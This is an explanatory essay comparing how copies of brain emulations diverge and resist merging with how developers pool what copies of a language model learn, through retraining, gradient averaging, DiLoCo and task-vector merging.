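# Pooling learned experience across copies of an AI model, compared with brain emulations whose copies diverge

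## Copies of a person and copies of a model

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. A large language model is a neural network that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous body of writing. Both are software, so anyone with the files and enough hardware could run a thousand copies of either. After copying, each emulation would go on learning separately, as a person does, and nobody knows how to combine what two of them have learned in one mind. Copies of a language model mostly learn nothing lasting while they work, but the company that runs them can pool their experience, which means collecting it and making it available to every copy. It can do this by saving records of their work, training a new version of the model on those records and replacing every copy with that version.

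### What an emulation would be

Emulation is attractive because it might work without anyone understanding how a brain thinks. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared it to porting a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the whole program if she knows the language it is written in. For a brain, the language is the behavior of small units such as nerve cells and synapses, the junctions through which one cell signals to another. Researchers would need a good enough model of how each kind of unit responds to its neighbors. They would then take one brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. A computer simulating these units should respond to a given input much as the original brain would. Hanson called the result an "upload" in 1994 and later an "em".

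Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation only if it also produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

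No emulation of a human exists, and none is close. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show individual synapses is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole. When researchers released the images, reviewers had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a computer model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but its builders had to estimate the wiring from coarse brain scans, and it ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

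Work on small animals is much further along. The largest complete brain map so far, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced in September 2026, covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Within days people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies." The map gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but not how strong each synapse is or how long a signal takes to cross it, so anyone building a simulation has to guess these values or fit them. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and a well-established wiring diagram. Models of it reproduce some of its behavior, but scientists have still not managed to emulate its brain activity, according to the doctoral student Davy Deng in the McGovern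 Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*

Brains learn by changing their own wiring, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* lists plasticity among the components that no existing brain model combines. An emulation without it would resemble a patient who can hold a conversation but form no new lasting memories. Claims about how copies would learn and drift apart assume emulations with plasticity, like those Hanson and others write about, and nobody has built one.

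### The moment of copying

If someone builds a brain emulation, it could be copied by reading out its state and writing it into a second machine while the first keeps running, as Hanson's 1994 essay describes. At that instant the two minds are identical, with the same memories, the same skills and the same half-finished thought. They begin to differ once they have different experiences, such as when one answers the telephone and the other doesn't. This growing difference is called divergence.

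An emulation could copy herself today, again next month and again in ten years, and her copies could do the same. Hanson expected this to produce a "zoo" of entities, some nearly indistinguishable and others related only by a shared youth. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) calls all the emulations copied from one original human, whether directly or through other copies, a clan. Members of a clan share everything up to the point where their branches split, and after that only what they tell one another.

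Most of the emulations, or ems, in Hanson's imagined economy are short-lived. A spur is a copy made for one brief task, often an hour's work, after which it ends or retires. Hanson thinks ems would come to see a spur's ending as an episode they had chosen not to remember rather than as a death. Whether or not he is right about the psychology, most of what a spur learns is lost after its task, and in that respect it is the kind of emulation most like a language model at work.

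### Weights, training and context

A language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers many times, and produces a probability for each word, or in most models each word fragment, that might come next. The billions of numbers it multiplies by are called its weights, and they contain whatever the model has retained from its training about subjects such as French grammar or contract law.

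Training begins with weights that are more or less random and improves them in small steps. Take a sentence from a contract: "The seller shall deliver the", with "goods" as the next word. Suppose the network gives "goods" a probability of 10%. The training program turns this into a measure of error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability, which here is about 2.3 and would be zero if the network had been certain of the right word. Calculus then supplies a slope for every weight: how fast the error would rise if that one weight went up a little. The gradient is the full list of these slopes. The program uses it to move every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

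new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

After one such gradient step, the network might give "goods" a probability of 11%. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. Each step changes very many weights, and each weight affects many predictions, so nobody can identify a single weight that stores the rule about late delivery.

Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a model that already works, using a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer who wanted a model to draft better leases could fine-tune it on ten thousand good ones. In reinforcement learning, the network makes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from example answers. A person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Both methods produce a changed set of weights, which the developer can save and put into use.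 A saved version is called a checkpoint.

A developer deploys a model by loading one checkpoint onto many machines. Each running copy, called an instance, has the same weights but its own conversation or task. An instance's context is the text it works from: instructions, documents, and everything the user and the instance have written so far. With a sixty-page lease in its context, an instance can answer questions about clause 14 that general training could not have prepared it for. It can also pick up a client's preferences over an afternoon. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 conference paper, treats the context as a fast way for a model to learn and the weights as a slow one. But learning in context does not change the weights, so anything held only in the context is lost when the conversation ends unless someone has saved it.

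The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing the model ensures that customers use the same one that testers examined, but it also means that the model gains nothing from being used. According to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a deployed system can accumulate logs and documents and still be no better on day 500 than on day one.

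Working changes an emulation, whether or not anyone wants it to, and the change stays in the copy that did the work. A language model's weights change only through separate training, and somebody has to decide to do that training, supply the data and pay for the computing. Copies of a model therefore don't pool their experience unless a developer arranges it. A company could run a million instances for ten years, delete the records every night, and finish with exactly the weights it started with.

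The difference comes from how developers now run these models, and they could run them differently. If a developer let each instance adjust its own weights as it worked, the instances would diverge too. The developer would then have a problem rather like that of a clan of emulations, because each instance would have learned things the others had not.

### A thousand contract lawyers

Hanson's 1994 essay describes an uploaded contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. Hanson argues that if the lawyer keeps accepting such offers as long as each new copy can earn enough to make its life worth living, a large fraction of all contract lawyers should end up being copies of her. Suppose 1,000 of these copies were made on the same morning and each worked for a different client for a year.

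On the first day the copies know exactly the same things. By December the copy who went to a shipping company knows its charter contracts, which of its suppliers always pay late, and how much its finance director will concede in a negotiation. Another copy has the equivalent knowledge of a hospital group. Each has gained a year of experience since January, so the clan has gained 1,000 lawyer-years, but each copy has only her own year to draw on unless she asks the others.

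Copies of an emulated lawyer can tell each other what they have learned. If each of 1,000 copies gives a one-hour talk to all the rest, every copy listens to 999 hours of talks, about half of a 2,000-hour working year. The clan therefore spends roughly half of its next year's labor on teaching, and each lawyer gets a one-hour account of each other copy's year. Running the listeners at ten times the speed would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost, because Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed. Copies who think alike and share a vocabulary might teach each other faster than strangers do, but they would still be passing on summaries of their experience.

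Unlike a law firm, a clan can also pick the copy whose year turned out most useful, say the shipping lawyer, and make 999 more of her. All 1,000 then remember the shipping year in full, but none remembers the hospital, because copying doesn't merge the experience of different copies. To keep the hospital knowledge, the clan has to keep the hospital lawyer running too, or at least store her.

Suppose 1,000 instances of a language model serve the same 1,000 clients for a year, and the developer saves nothing. Each client's work runs through many separate conversations, and within each one the instance can make good use of whatever is in its context. But in December every instance has the same weights it had in January, so the one serving the shipping company knows no more about shipping than the one serving the hospital, and the group knows only what a single instance knew on the first day.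 The emulations are plainly better off in this case. If a client keeps a file of notes and puts it into the context each morning, the instance can work from those notes, but it still lacks anything the file omits.

Suppose instead that the developer has kept the records, with the clients' permission. It sorts them, marks which drafts held up and which ended in a dispute, trains the model on them and loads the new checkpoint for all 1,000 clients. Every instance now starts with something from each of the 1,000 years, but training on a transcript does not give a model the equivalent of the lawyer's memory of having been there. Gradient steps are good at strengthening patterns that recur across many clients, such as a clause that keeps causing trouble, but much less dependable for retaining a remark that one director made once. A further problem in legal work is that some of what the model retains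 may be confidential.

The developer might get 1,000 years of training for the price of one round of retraining, while the clan would have to pay for every year separately. The size of this advantage depends on what the retraining costs and how much of the experience the model retains. Hanson expected the economics of training emulations to resemble those of software, with a large initial cost that the seller recovers over many copies, so the clan's copies would also start with some training.

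The shipping lawyer and the hospital lawyer specialize just by living through different years, whereas pooling brings all the instances of a model back to the same weights. One very experienced generalist may be worth more than 1,000 specialists, or the shipping company may find that its instance has become slightly worse at shipping. Hanson suspected that a large family of copies would be at a disadvantage in creative trades because its members would think too much alike. Instances with identical weights may be even more alike, since they have not had separate lives to set them apart.

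Emulations that have diverged can also come into conflict. Hanson thought that some families of copies would be very loyal and others would fight constantly, and he asked which copies the law should punish for a crime committed by one. Instances that share a checkpoint have less cause for conflict, but if the December retraining introduces a bad habit, it reaches all 1,000 clients on the same day.

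The two cases also differ in who owns the year's learning. The emulated shipping lawyer takes hers with her when she changes jobs, and can ask for a higher fee because of it. The developer has the records of the model instance's work for the shipping company, and the company may find next year that its disputes have helped to train the AI lawyer representing its opponent.

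## Why emulations that have diverged are hard to merge

A clan that could merge its members could combine the shipping lawyer and the hospital lawyer into one lawyer who remembered both years, instead of having to choose between them. Hanson assumes that emulations can't do this, and much of his em economy depends on that assumption, including the spurs whose work nobody remembers. "Can't" might mean that merging is impossible in principle, or only that the people running early emulations won't know how to do it, or that they will know how but find that it costs more than it is worth. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

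### Emulations as black boxes

In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson described emulations as opaque. An operator can only switch one on or off, copy it, erase it or change its speed. Nobody can combine one em's music with another's memory of a Christmas vacation, because "You just don't know how to edit it." The book allows for slightly more editing. In his summary of the chapter on assumptions, Hanson writes that complex brains will still be poorly understood, so ems "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks". He also expects ems to read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. That might tell the shipping lawyer what the hospital lawyer is thinking at the moment, but it would not give her what the hospital lawyer learned from a year of work.

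Builders who copy a brain into a computer without understanding how it works won't know how to edit it, which would also limit medicine for emulations. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson suggests that emulations may deal with depression or lovesickness by going back to a copy saved before the trouble began, instead of looking for a cure.

Hanson calls opacity a simplifying assumption, which he makes in order to reach definite conclusions. It is not a finding about brains.

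### Hinton's comparison of brains and digital copies

The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, gives a more general reason why people pool so little of what they learn. He imagines a brain-like computer, built from low-power analog parts, that learns to exploit the quirks of its own hardware. What it learned would be useless on any other machine and would be lost when the hardware failed. A younger machine could pick up the knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, a kind of education Hinton calls "slow and painful". Digital copies of one model can do much better, because thousands of them can study different data and share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights.

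Hinton says a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, according to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his talks. (One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question.) In a podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits when they average their changes. That equals ten billion sentences, which would take a person almost 1,600 years to say at one every five seconds. In a lecture summarized by Stellar Moments, Hinton imagines a thousand students who share weights while each takes a different university course. After a few years, they would all know the content of all thousand courses.

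The trillion bits are the size of the message, but a copy may have learned far less than that. Suppose one copy reads a ten-page contract and sends the others a trillion weight changes. It calculated them from the contract and from weights that every copy already has, so any other copy could calculate the same changes from the ten pages. Sending the changes saves the other copies that calculation, which may be well worth doing, but it gives them no more new information than the contract would. The size of the message matters less than the fact that every copy can use it.

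An emulation is digital too, so its knowledge need not be lost when its hardware fails. The clan could send everything the hospital lawyer had learned to the shipping lawyer overnight, as a complete file of the hospital lawyer. But the shipping lawyer could only run the file, which would again leave two separate lawyers. Emulations could avoid the limited bandwidth of speech, but merging them would still be difficult because they would learn as brains do.

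### Adding two sets of changes

Averaging works for Hinton's digital agents because the slopes used in training can be averaged. Two copies of a model start from the same weights, and each calculates the slope for a given weight on its own data. If the two sets of data are the same size, the slope for all the data together is the average of the two slopes. So when the copies average their changes and both adopt the result, they take the same step that one copy would have taken after training on all the data. They never get far apart because they repeat this after every step.

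Nobody knows of an equivalent for brains. Neuroscientists don't agree on what quantity, if any, a brain's synaptic changes serve to reduce, so they can't use the changes in two emulations to calculate what one emulation would have become if it had lived through both sets of experiences. The lawyers have also been apart for a year, and each change in one built on earlier changes that the other never had.

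Hanson thinks ems could afford to save an archive copy every five minutes of their own time, so the clan could see exactly what had changed in each lawyer by comparing both with the version saved on the morning of the copying. Programmers similarly merge two edited versions of a program by comparing both with their common ancestor, then accepting the edits that touch different lines and settling the remaining conflicts by hand. For the lawyers, though, the comparison would produce two enormous lists of altered synapses, and nobody could tell which alterations conflicted.

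Simple rules for combining the lists can fail, as a made-up example shows. A brain cell fires, making the lawyer wary, when its total input reaches 1.0. Before the copying, it receives 0.4 when a delivery is late, 0.5 when the contract has a penalty clause, and 0.4 when the supplier is new. The shipping lawyer learns to be wary of late deliveries under a penalty clause, and her late-delivery input rises to 0.5. The hospital lawyer learns to be wary of new suppliers under a penalty clause, and her new-supplier input rises to 0.5.

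| Situation | Before copying | Shipping lawyer | Hospital lawyer | Changes added | Changes averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery, penalty clause | 0.9 | 1.0 (fires) | 0.9 | 1.0 (fires) | 0.95 |
| New supplier, penalty clause | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 (fires) | 1.0 (fires) | 0.95 |
| Late delivery, new supplier | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 (fires) | 0.9 |

Averaging the changes loses both lessons. Adding them keeps both, but also makes the merged lawyer wary of any late delivery from a new supplier, which neither lawyer had learned. The example is simplified, since a real cell may have thousands of inputs and no single cell is likely to represent anything as well defined as a penalty clause. Artificial neurons can interfere with one another in the same way, but averaging artificial networks still works under some conditions. The example therefore shows why a clan would need a good rule for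 merging, without proving that no such rule exists.

Merging should cause more interference the longer the copies have been apart, though nobody has an emulation to test this on. When changes are very small, their combined effect is roughly the sum of their separate effects, so copies that split ten minutes ago may be much easier to merge than copies that split months ago.

The two lists would not match item by item. Learning in a brain creates some synapses and removes others, so the shipping lawyer will have synapses that the hospital lawyer lacks. The clan could treat a missing synapse as having zero strength, but averaging would then halve the strength of every new synapse that only one of them had formed.

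The clan also couldn't easily pick out the memories and copy only those. According to Conscious Entities (2017), a blog about consciousness, memories are almost certainly not distinct items that can pass from one mind to another, though philosophers often assume so in their thought experiments. The psychologist Lashley proposed that memories are spread across many neurons, an idea that first interested Hinton in the brain, as he recalls in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). Hinton thinks people construct a memory when they need it, influenced by everything they have learned since. His example, in the talk that TeamDay summarizes, is John Dean's testimony about Watergate. Dean was trying to tell the truth and got the gist right, but he described meetings that never happened.

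If Hinton is right, the hospital lawyer's memory of a negotiation depends partly on what she now knows and feels about hospitals. Anyone who copied the memory would have to copy some of that knowledge and feeling too. A year of hearing suppliers' excuses may have taught her facts about suppliers and made her distrust salesmen in general, and many of the same synapses may be involved in both.

### Connecting the minds instead

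Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, propose leaving both brains whole and building connections between them. Each brain would gradually learn to use the other's signals, until each mind could access anything the other could consciously recall. This gets around the missing rule, because the brains would merge by learning. They give the example of an economist and a physicist, whose subjects might be linked in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both could see. In conversation the two would probably miss the link, since neither would know which part of his own subject was worth explaining. A joined mind could notice it with little effort.

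The main evidence comes from patients who have had surgery to cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibers that connects the two halves of the brain. After the operation, each half has its own knowledge, preferences and attention, which Sotala and Valpola interpret as two conscious minds. They reason that connecting two brains should conversely produce one mind with access to the knowledge of both. They think this would take a similar number of connections, or at least millions. The brain implant they cite, which let a patient control a robotic hand by thought, had 96 electrodes. Even one million connections would require about 10,000 times as many.

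Connecting emulated brains wouldn't require electrodes. Sotala and Valpola write that if one computer emulated both Albert's brain and Bob's, connecting one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's might be essentially the same as connecting two of Albert's own. The number of connections is therefore not what makes emulations hard to merge.

The comparison with split-brain patients is weaker than it looks, because the halves of a normal brain develop together and exchange signals throughout life. Two copies of a lawyer who diverged a year ago each have a complete brain, and those brains have never exchanged signals. Sotala and Valpola accept that each part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has to learn what signals from elsewhere mean. They expect a brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with an artificial extension. Copies of one person should be easier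 to join than strangers, because engineers would know which cells in the two brains corresponded before the copies diverged.

Directly connecting two emulated lawyers would also probably leave their employer with one lawyer running on twice the hardware, because a brain seems to support only one stream of conscious attention. If the clan then cut the connection, there would be two lawyers again, and neither would have the other's knowledge, except for anything that had passed between them while they were joined. Some knowledge does seem to pass between the halves of an animal's brain. Several species of mammal sleep with one half of the brain at a time, and the half that was asleep doesn't remember what happened until both halves have been awake together.

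Sotala and Valpola prefer to connect people through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex, to allow more than one stream of attention. Each brain would first adapt to its own exocortex. The exocortices would then connect to each other, perhaps through a standard interface that people learn once, like a language. Several streams of thought could run at the same time, each with its own short-lived activity. All of them would use the same synapses, so whatever one learned would be available to the rest.

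The plan depends on the cortex working in much the same way everywhere. Sotala and Valpola cite experiments on young animals in which surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes to the area that normally handles hearing, and that area developed visual representations. Adults can also learn to see, in a sense, through a display that stimulates the tongue. These findings are good evidence that cortex can learn to use an unfamiliar signal, but weaker evidence that one brain can make sense of what another has already stored.

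The exocortex has the same problem as the two lists. Sotala and Valpola write that creating a shared memory requires combining the synaptic changes from each stream of attention, but they don't say how. If all the streams used the same synapses from the start, each change could be absorbed while it was still small, much as Hinton's digital agents average after every step. This would prevent minds from diverging, but it would not help two lawyers who had already spent a year apart.

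### Reluctant minds and expendable copies

Even if the engineering worked, some minds would refuse to merge. Sotala and Valpola point out that two minds may have different goals, or may discover only after merging that they do. In their example, two communists merge and then discover that one wants to promote Leninism and the other Maoism. Some people would decline because they want to stay who they are, have secrets to keep, or don't trust the other side. An enemy could even build a flawed mind to damage the group it joins. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a complete merger kills the two original people, and whether the new person has to honor the contracts they signed.

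Copies of one lawyer would avoid some of these difficulties. After a year apart, they would probably still want much the same things, and they would trust each other more easily than strangers would. But confidentiality would be a greater obstacle for them than for most people. If the shipping company were suing the hospital, for example, their two lawyers could hardly merge without breaching it.

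The technical barrier may be easier to overcome if some emulations are willing to be deleted. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) is about groups of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. According to Sotala and Valpola, Shulman thinks that emulations who accept deletion and experiments could probably overcome many technical problems. Researchers could make copies of an emulation, modify and test them, delete the failures, and give the computing power to copies that did better. An emulation who saw deletion as no different from brief amnesia might easily agree.

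This reply to Hanson is serious because people can often improve something by trial and error without understanding it. Speed would also help. Hanson's best guess is that a typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human, so researchers could follow a merged lawyer through a year of her life in under nine hours. They could test whether the merge had worked by giving her a shipping contract and a hospital contract and asking what she remembered.

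Trial and error would help researchers merge emulations only if they could tell that some failures were better than others. A brain has far too many synapses for them to try combinations at random, and if every attempt left the merged mind equally confused, they would learn little from repeated attempts. They would do better to start from a plausible merging rule with a few adjustable settings, but finding one would take some of the understanding that trial and error was supposed to make unnecessary. If emulations are people, the failed mergers would be people too. Even if the emulations agreed in advance to deletion after a failed merger, that wouldn't mean they had agreed to whatever the merged mind might experience.

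### Impossible, unavailable or too expensive

None of these arguments shows that merging is impossible. If the lawyer had worked for the shipping company for one year and the hospital for the next, her brain would hold both years, so such a brain is possible. Merging two copies means producing that brain, or something close to it, without anyone living through the two years in turn. That may be extremely hard, but Hanson doesn't say it can't be done. When asked about merging at the end of his talk, he discussed who would want it.

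It is easier to argue that early emulations couldn't merge. Builders could create them without knowing how brains store information, and every proposed method of merging needs either more knowledge or a great many experiments. How much this matters depends on how long the early period lasts. Hanson expects the era of emulations to last perhaps a year or two by human clocks, but to seem like several thousand years to a typical emulation. In that time, very able minds with exact records of their own brains would probably make some progress on merging.

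Rafal Smigrodzki raised a similar objection in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange with Hanson (2016). He argued that an emulation could keep its most important memories and attitudes and clear out the rest, because the brain is modular and organizes itself from a small number of principles, and because neuroscience will have advanced enormously by the time anyone can build an emulation. As evidence, he pointed to devices that use a few hundred electrodes to move a limb, bypassing the spinal cord and parts of the brain. Hanson replied that this one result doesn't show the brain to be more modular than most software. He compared the brain to decades-old financial programs that survive only as machine code, and said that even with dozens of them it would be very hard to work out a clean, general version. He added that programmers who try to rejuvenate old software have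 only limited success.

Neither of them could settle how modular the brain is. Hanson's comparison is a good reason to expect slow progress, but several thousand years of it might be enough.

Even if ems learned how to merge, Hanson thinks a merged em would probably have the fragility of both originals added together. Brains, like software, become less flexible as they adapt to particular circumstances, so he expects an em's career to last perhaps a century before younger versions replace her. Suppose fragility grows with years lived. If two copies made at age 50 spent ten years apart and then merged, the merged lawyer would have fifty shared years and ten from each copy, making her as inflexible as a 70-year-old. If all 1,000 contract lawyers merged after one year apart, the merged lawyer would have more than 1,000 years of experience and be far past retirement. Hanson therefore expects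 merging to appeal mainly to retirees, who run slowly and for whom fragility matters less.

He gave no evidence that fragility adds up in this way, and a merger that kept only the useful parts of each year might age the lawyer much less. But running one lawyer at double speed would be simpler than merging two copies. The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so a year at double speed costs about as much as running two copies for a year at normal speed. The lawyer can do both jobs, remember both and finish two years older. If merging ages an em as much as living through the work would, it is worthwhile only when the work has to happen in two places at once or when the copies already exist.

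Even if Hanson's ems could merge a spur's memories, they often wouldn't want to, because many tasks aren't worth remembering. A spur saves money partly because she doesn't need to rest after the task, and an em who takes back the spur's memories uses up some of her own remaining flexibility.

Better knowledge of how experience changes synapses could make merging easier. If researchers could calculate what a year at the hospital would do to the shipping lawyer's brain, using much less computation than running her for a year, the clan could give her that year's experience directly. Knowing which synaptic changes hold which knowledge would help at least as much. The clan could then copy the hospital's purchasing rules into her without the hospital lawyer's dislike of the hospital's director, and perhaps without most of the aging. Sotala and Valpola list as an open question whether memories and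 knowledge can move from one mind to another without taking values and goals along.

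## Combining what separate copies of a model have learned

A clan of brain emulations has no method for combining two brains that have spent a year apart, but developers of neural networks have several for combining copies of a model. They have these methods because training a large model already means running many copies of it on different data. The methods suit different amounts of divergence. Synchronized training combines the copies after every step, and periodic averaging does so after tens or hundreds of steps. Merging combines models after they have finished training separately. Distillation can pass knowledge between models that never shared any weights, but it takes far more computation than merging.

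### Averaging at every step

In synchronized training, a developer loads the same weights onto many machines and gives each copy a different part of the next batch of text. Each copy calculates its gradient, the machines average the gradients, and every copy makes the same change. If copy k has read n_k of the batch's n examples and its gradient is g_k, the rule is

w_new = w_old − (step size) × the sum over all copies of (n_k / n) × g_k

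The copies' updates are averaged, with each weighted by how much data that copy has read. As with Hinton's digital agents, this gives the update that one copy would have made on all the data. Every copy applies this same update, so the copies never diverge.

The practical difficulties are that, at every step, each copy has to send a gradient as large as the model itself and wait for the slowest of the others. That works inside a data center with fast cables, but not over ordinary connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that for a model with 671 billion weights, trained on machines with home internet connections, a single exchange would take about eight days and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

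Hardware failures are the other difficulty, since one broken chip can hold up all the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) simulates a system of 1.2 million chips, each of which fails about once a year, so that one fails about every 26 seconds. Synchronized training was doing useful work for only 27% of the available time, or 58% if it could continue with fewer chips while the broken ones recovered.

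### Averaging every so often

Copies can exchange much less if each of them takes many steps alone before they average. With K copies that have read equal amounts, the rule is

w_new = w_old + (1/K) × (the sum of the K copies' changes)

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed this method for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, calling it federated averaging. Each phone would train on what its owner typed and send back only the change in its weights, so the text would never leave the phone. They showed that if every copy takes one plain gradient step, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the gradients. After two steps the results differ, because each copy computes its second gradient at weights the other copies don't have.

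McMahan and colleagues warned that the average of two good networks can be arbitrarily bad. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its error, or loss, is (w² − 1)². Two copies that settle at w = +1 and w = −1 each have zero loss, but their average, w = 0, has a loss of 1, the highest between those points. Further training by gradient descent wouldn't improve the average, because the slope of the loss, 4w(w² − 1), is zero there.

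These two copies must have started on different sides of zero. Any copy that starts at 0.5 and moves downhill in small steps ends up at +1. If two such copies train on slightly different data, one might stop at 0.9 and the other at 1.1, where the losses are about 0.036 and 0.044. Averaging them gives 1.0, where the loss is zero. So although averaging ruins two models that lie in different valleys, it can improve two that lie on either side of the same one.

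Large networks have a huge number of equivalent valleys, partly because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. One network may detect closed loops with its fifth unit and another with its ninth. Both can read handwriting equally well, but averaging their weights blends unrelated detectors. Copies of one trained network start with the same detectors in the same places, so they usually stay in the same valley. But they can end up in different valleys if they train separately for a long time, or if their ancestor was close to the top of a hump. In the one-weight example, slightly different data could send copies of an ancestor at 0.01 down opposite sides.

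McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks that learned to recognize handwritten digits. Each trained on its own 600 examples for 240 steps, by which point it was beginning to memorize them. When the networks had started from different random weights, their average did far worse than either of them. When they had started from the same random weights, the average had a much lower loss on the full set of digits than the better of the two. Those shared weights were untrained, so the networks had no knowledge in common at the start. But the networks were tiny by today's standards, and both learned the same task from the same kind of data.

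Copies of an emulated lawyer also have a common ancestor, which was already fully trained. If averaging their brains failed, it would probably not be because they had different starting points.

### How far periodic averaging stretches

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) applied periodic averaging to language models in *DiLoCo*, short for "distributed low-communication". Eight copies of a model with 150 million weights trained on text about different subjects, each taking 500 steps between exchanges. A central program averaged their changes and added momentum, so each update also continued partly in the direction of earlier rounds. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, where perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, and lower is better. This was slightly better than the 15.30 of synchronized training on the same amount of text, with 500 times less communication.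 A single copy that took all the steps one after another reached 14.72 but needed eight times as long.

The team also tried adding copies that each trained on a full share of additional text. The model's score improved from 16.23 with one copy to 15.02 with eight and 14.96 with 64. The last 56 copies trained on seven times as much text as the first eight but barely improved the model.

More recent experiments divide a fixed amount of training among more copies, which isolates how much divergence hurts performance. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* with a model of 178 million weights, averaging its copies every 30 steps. Synchronized training of the same model reached a loss of 2.881.

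| Number of copies | Loss with DiLoCo | Loss with a modified averaging rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.869 | 2.842 |
| 8 | 2.950 | 2.889 |
| 32 | 3.077 | 2.992 |
| 128 | 3.355 | 3.160 |

A loss of 2.881 means that the model typically gave the correct next word or word fragment a probability of about 5.6%. With 128 copies under DiLoCo, that probability fell to 3.5%. The modified rule, which Horoi and colleagues call IsoLoCo, stops a few strong directions from dominating the combined change. It removed about 40% of the loss that using 128 copies had added. With eight copies, lengthening the gap between exchanges from 30 steps to 240 also raised DiLoCo's loss, from 2.950 to 3.008.

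Splitting training among separate copies does less harm to larger models. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, found that using eight copies raised the loss by 3.9% over synchronized training for a model with 35 million weights, but by only 1.1% for one with 2.4 billion. Two copies did slightly better than synchronized training at the larger size, and again in test runs with 4 and 10 billion weights. Some of that advantage comes from the momentum, because a single copy with the same momentum beat ordinary training by 0.4% at 2.4 billion weights. Compared with that single copy, which is a fairer baseline, eight copies raised the loss by about 1.5%.

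Making up a small difference in loss can take a lot of extra computing. Epoch AI calculates from the figures of Charles and colleagues that a developer training with eight copies instead of one would need 1.5 times as much computing to get the same model. Extending the trend to 10,000 copies gives a factor of six, although nobody has tested anything near that number.

The largest model in Epoch AI's survey of internet training at the end of 2025, Consilience, had 40 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) then described a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion words and word fragments. Anyone with at least eight suitable processors could join or leave during the run. Every 30 steps, the participants averaged their changes to the weights. Each sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, heavily rounded, and kept the remainder to add to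 later rounds. One careless or hostile participant could damage the model for everyone, so a program chose whose changes went into the average. It ran quick checks on every participant, tested some of their changes on small samples of text to see whether they lowered the model's loss, and combined the results with a ranking built up over earlier rounds.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. It scored lower than Llama 2 on a test of everyday common sense, at 80.6% against 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison shows that averaging over the internet can produce a sound model of this size, but not that it can produce a leading one. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an early run of a larger model, with 100 billion weights. That system divides the model's layers among machines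 instead of averaging whole copies.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. Each group of machines trains continuously without waiting for the others, while a central program collects pieces of the weights from whichever groups are ready, averages them and sends the result back. A group that breaks down picks up the shared weights when it returns. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, eight groups spent 88% of the time on useful work. In real training runs with Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for synchronized training.

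### Merging finished models

Suppose that two developers start from the same model, and one fine-tunes it on mathematics while the other fine-tunes it on programming. They can subtract the starting weights from each finished model to get two lists of changes, known as task vectors. Adding the lists back to the starting weights gives one merged model:

merged weights = starting weights + λ × (the sum of the task vectors)

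The developers choose the multiplier λ by testing a few values. Horoi and colleagues point out that the method uses the same arithmetic as periodic averaging, but applies it once after a long separation instead of many times after short ones. It needs no training data and hardly any computing.

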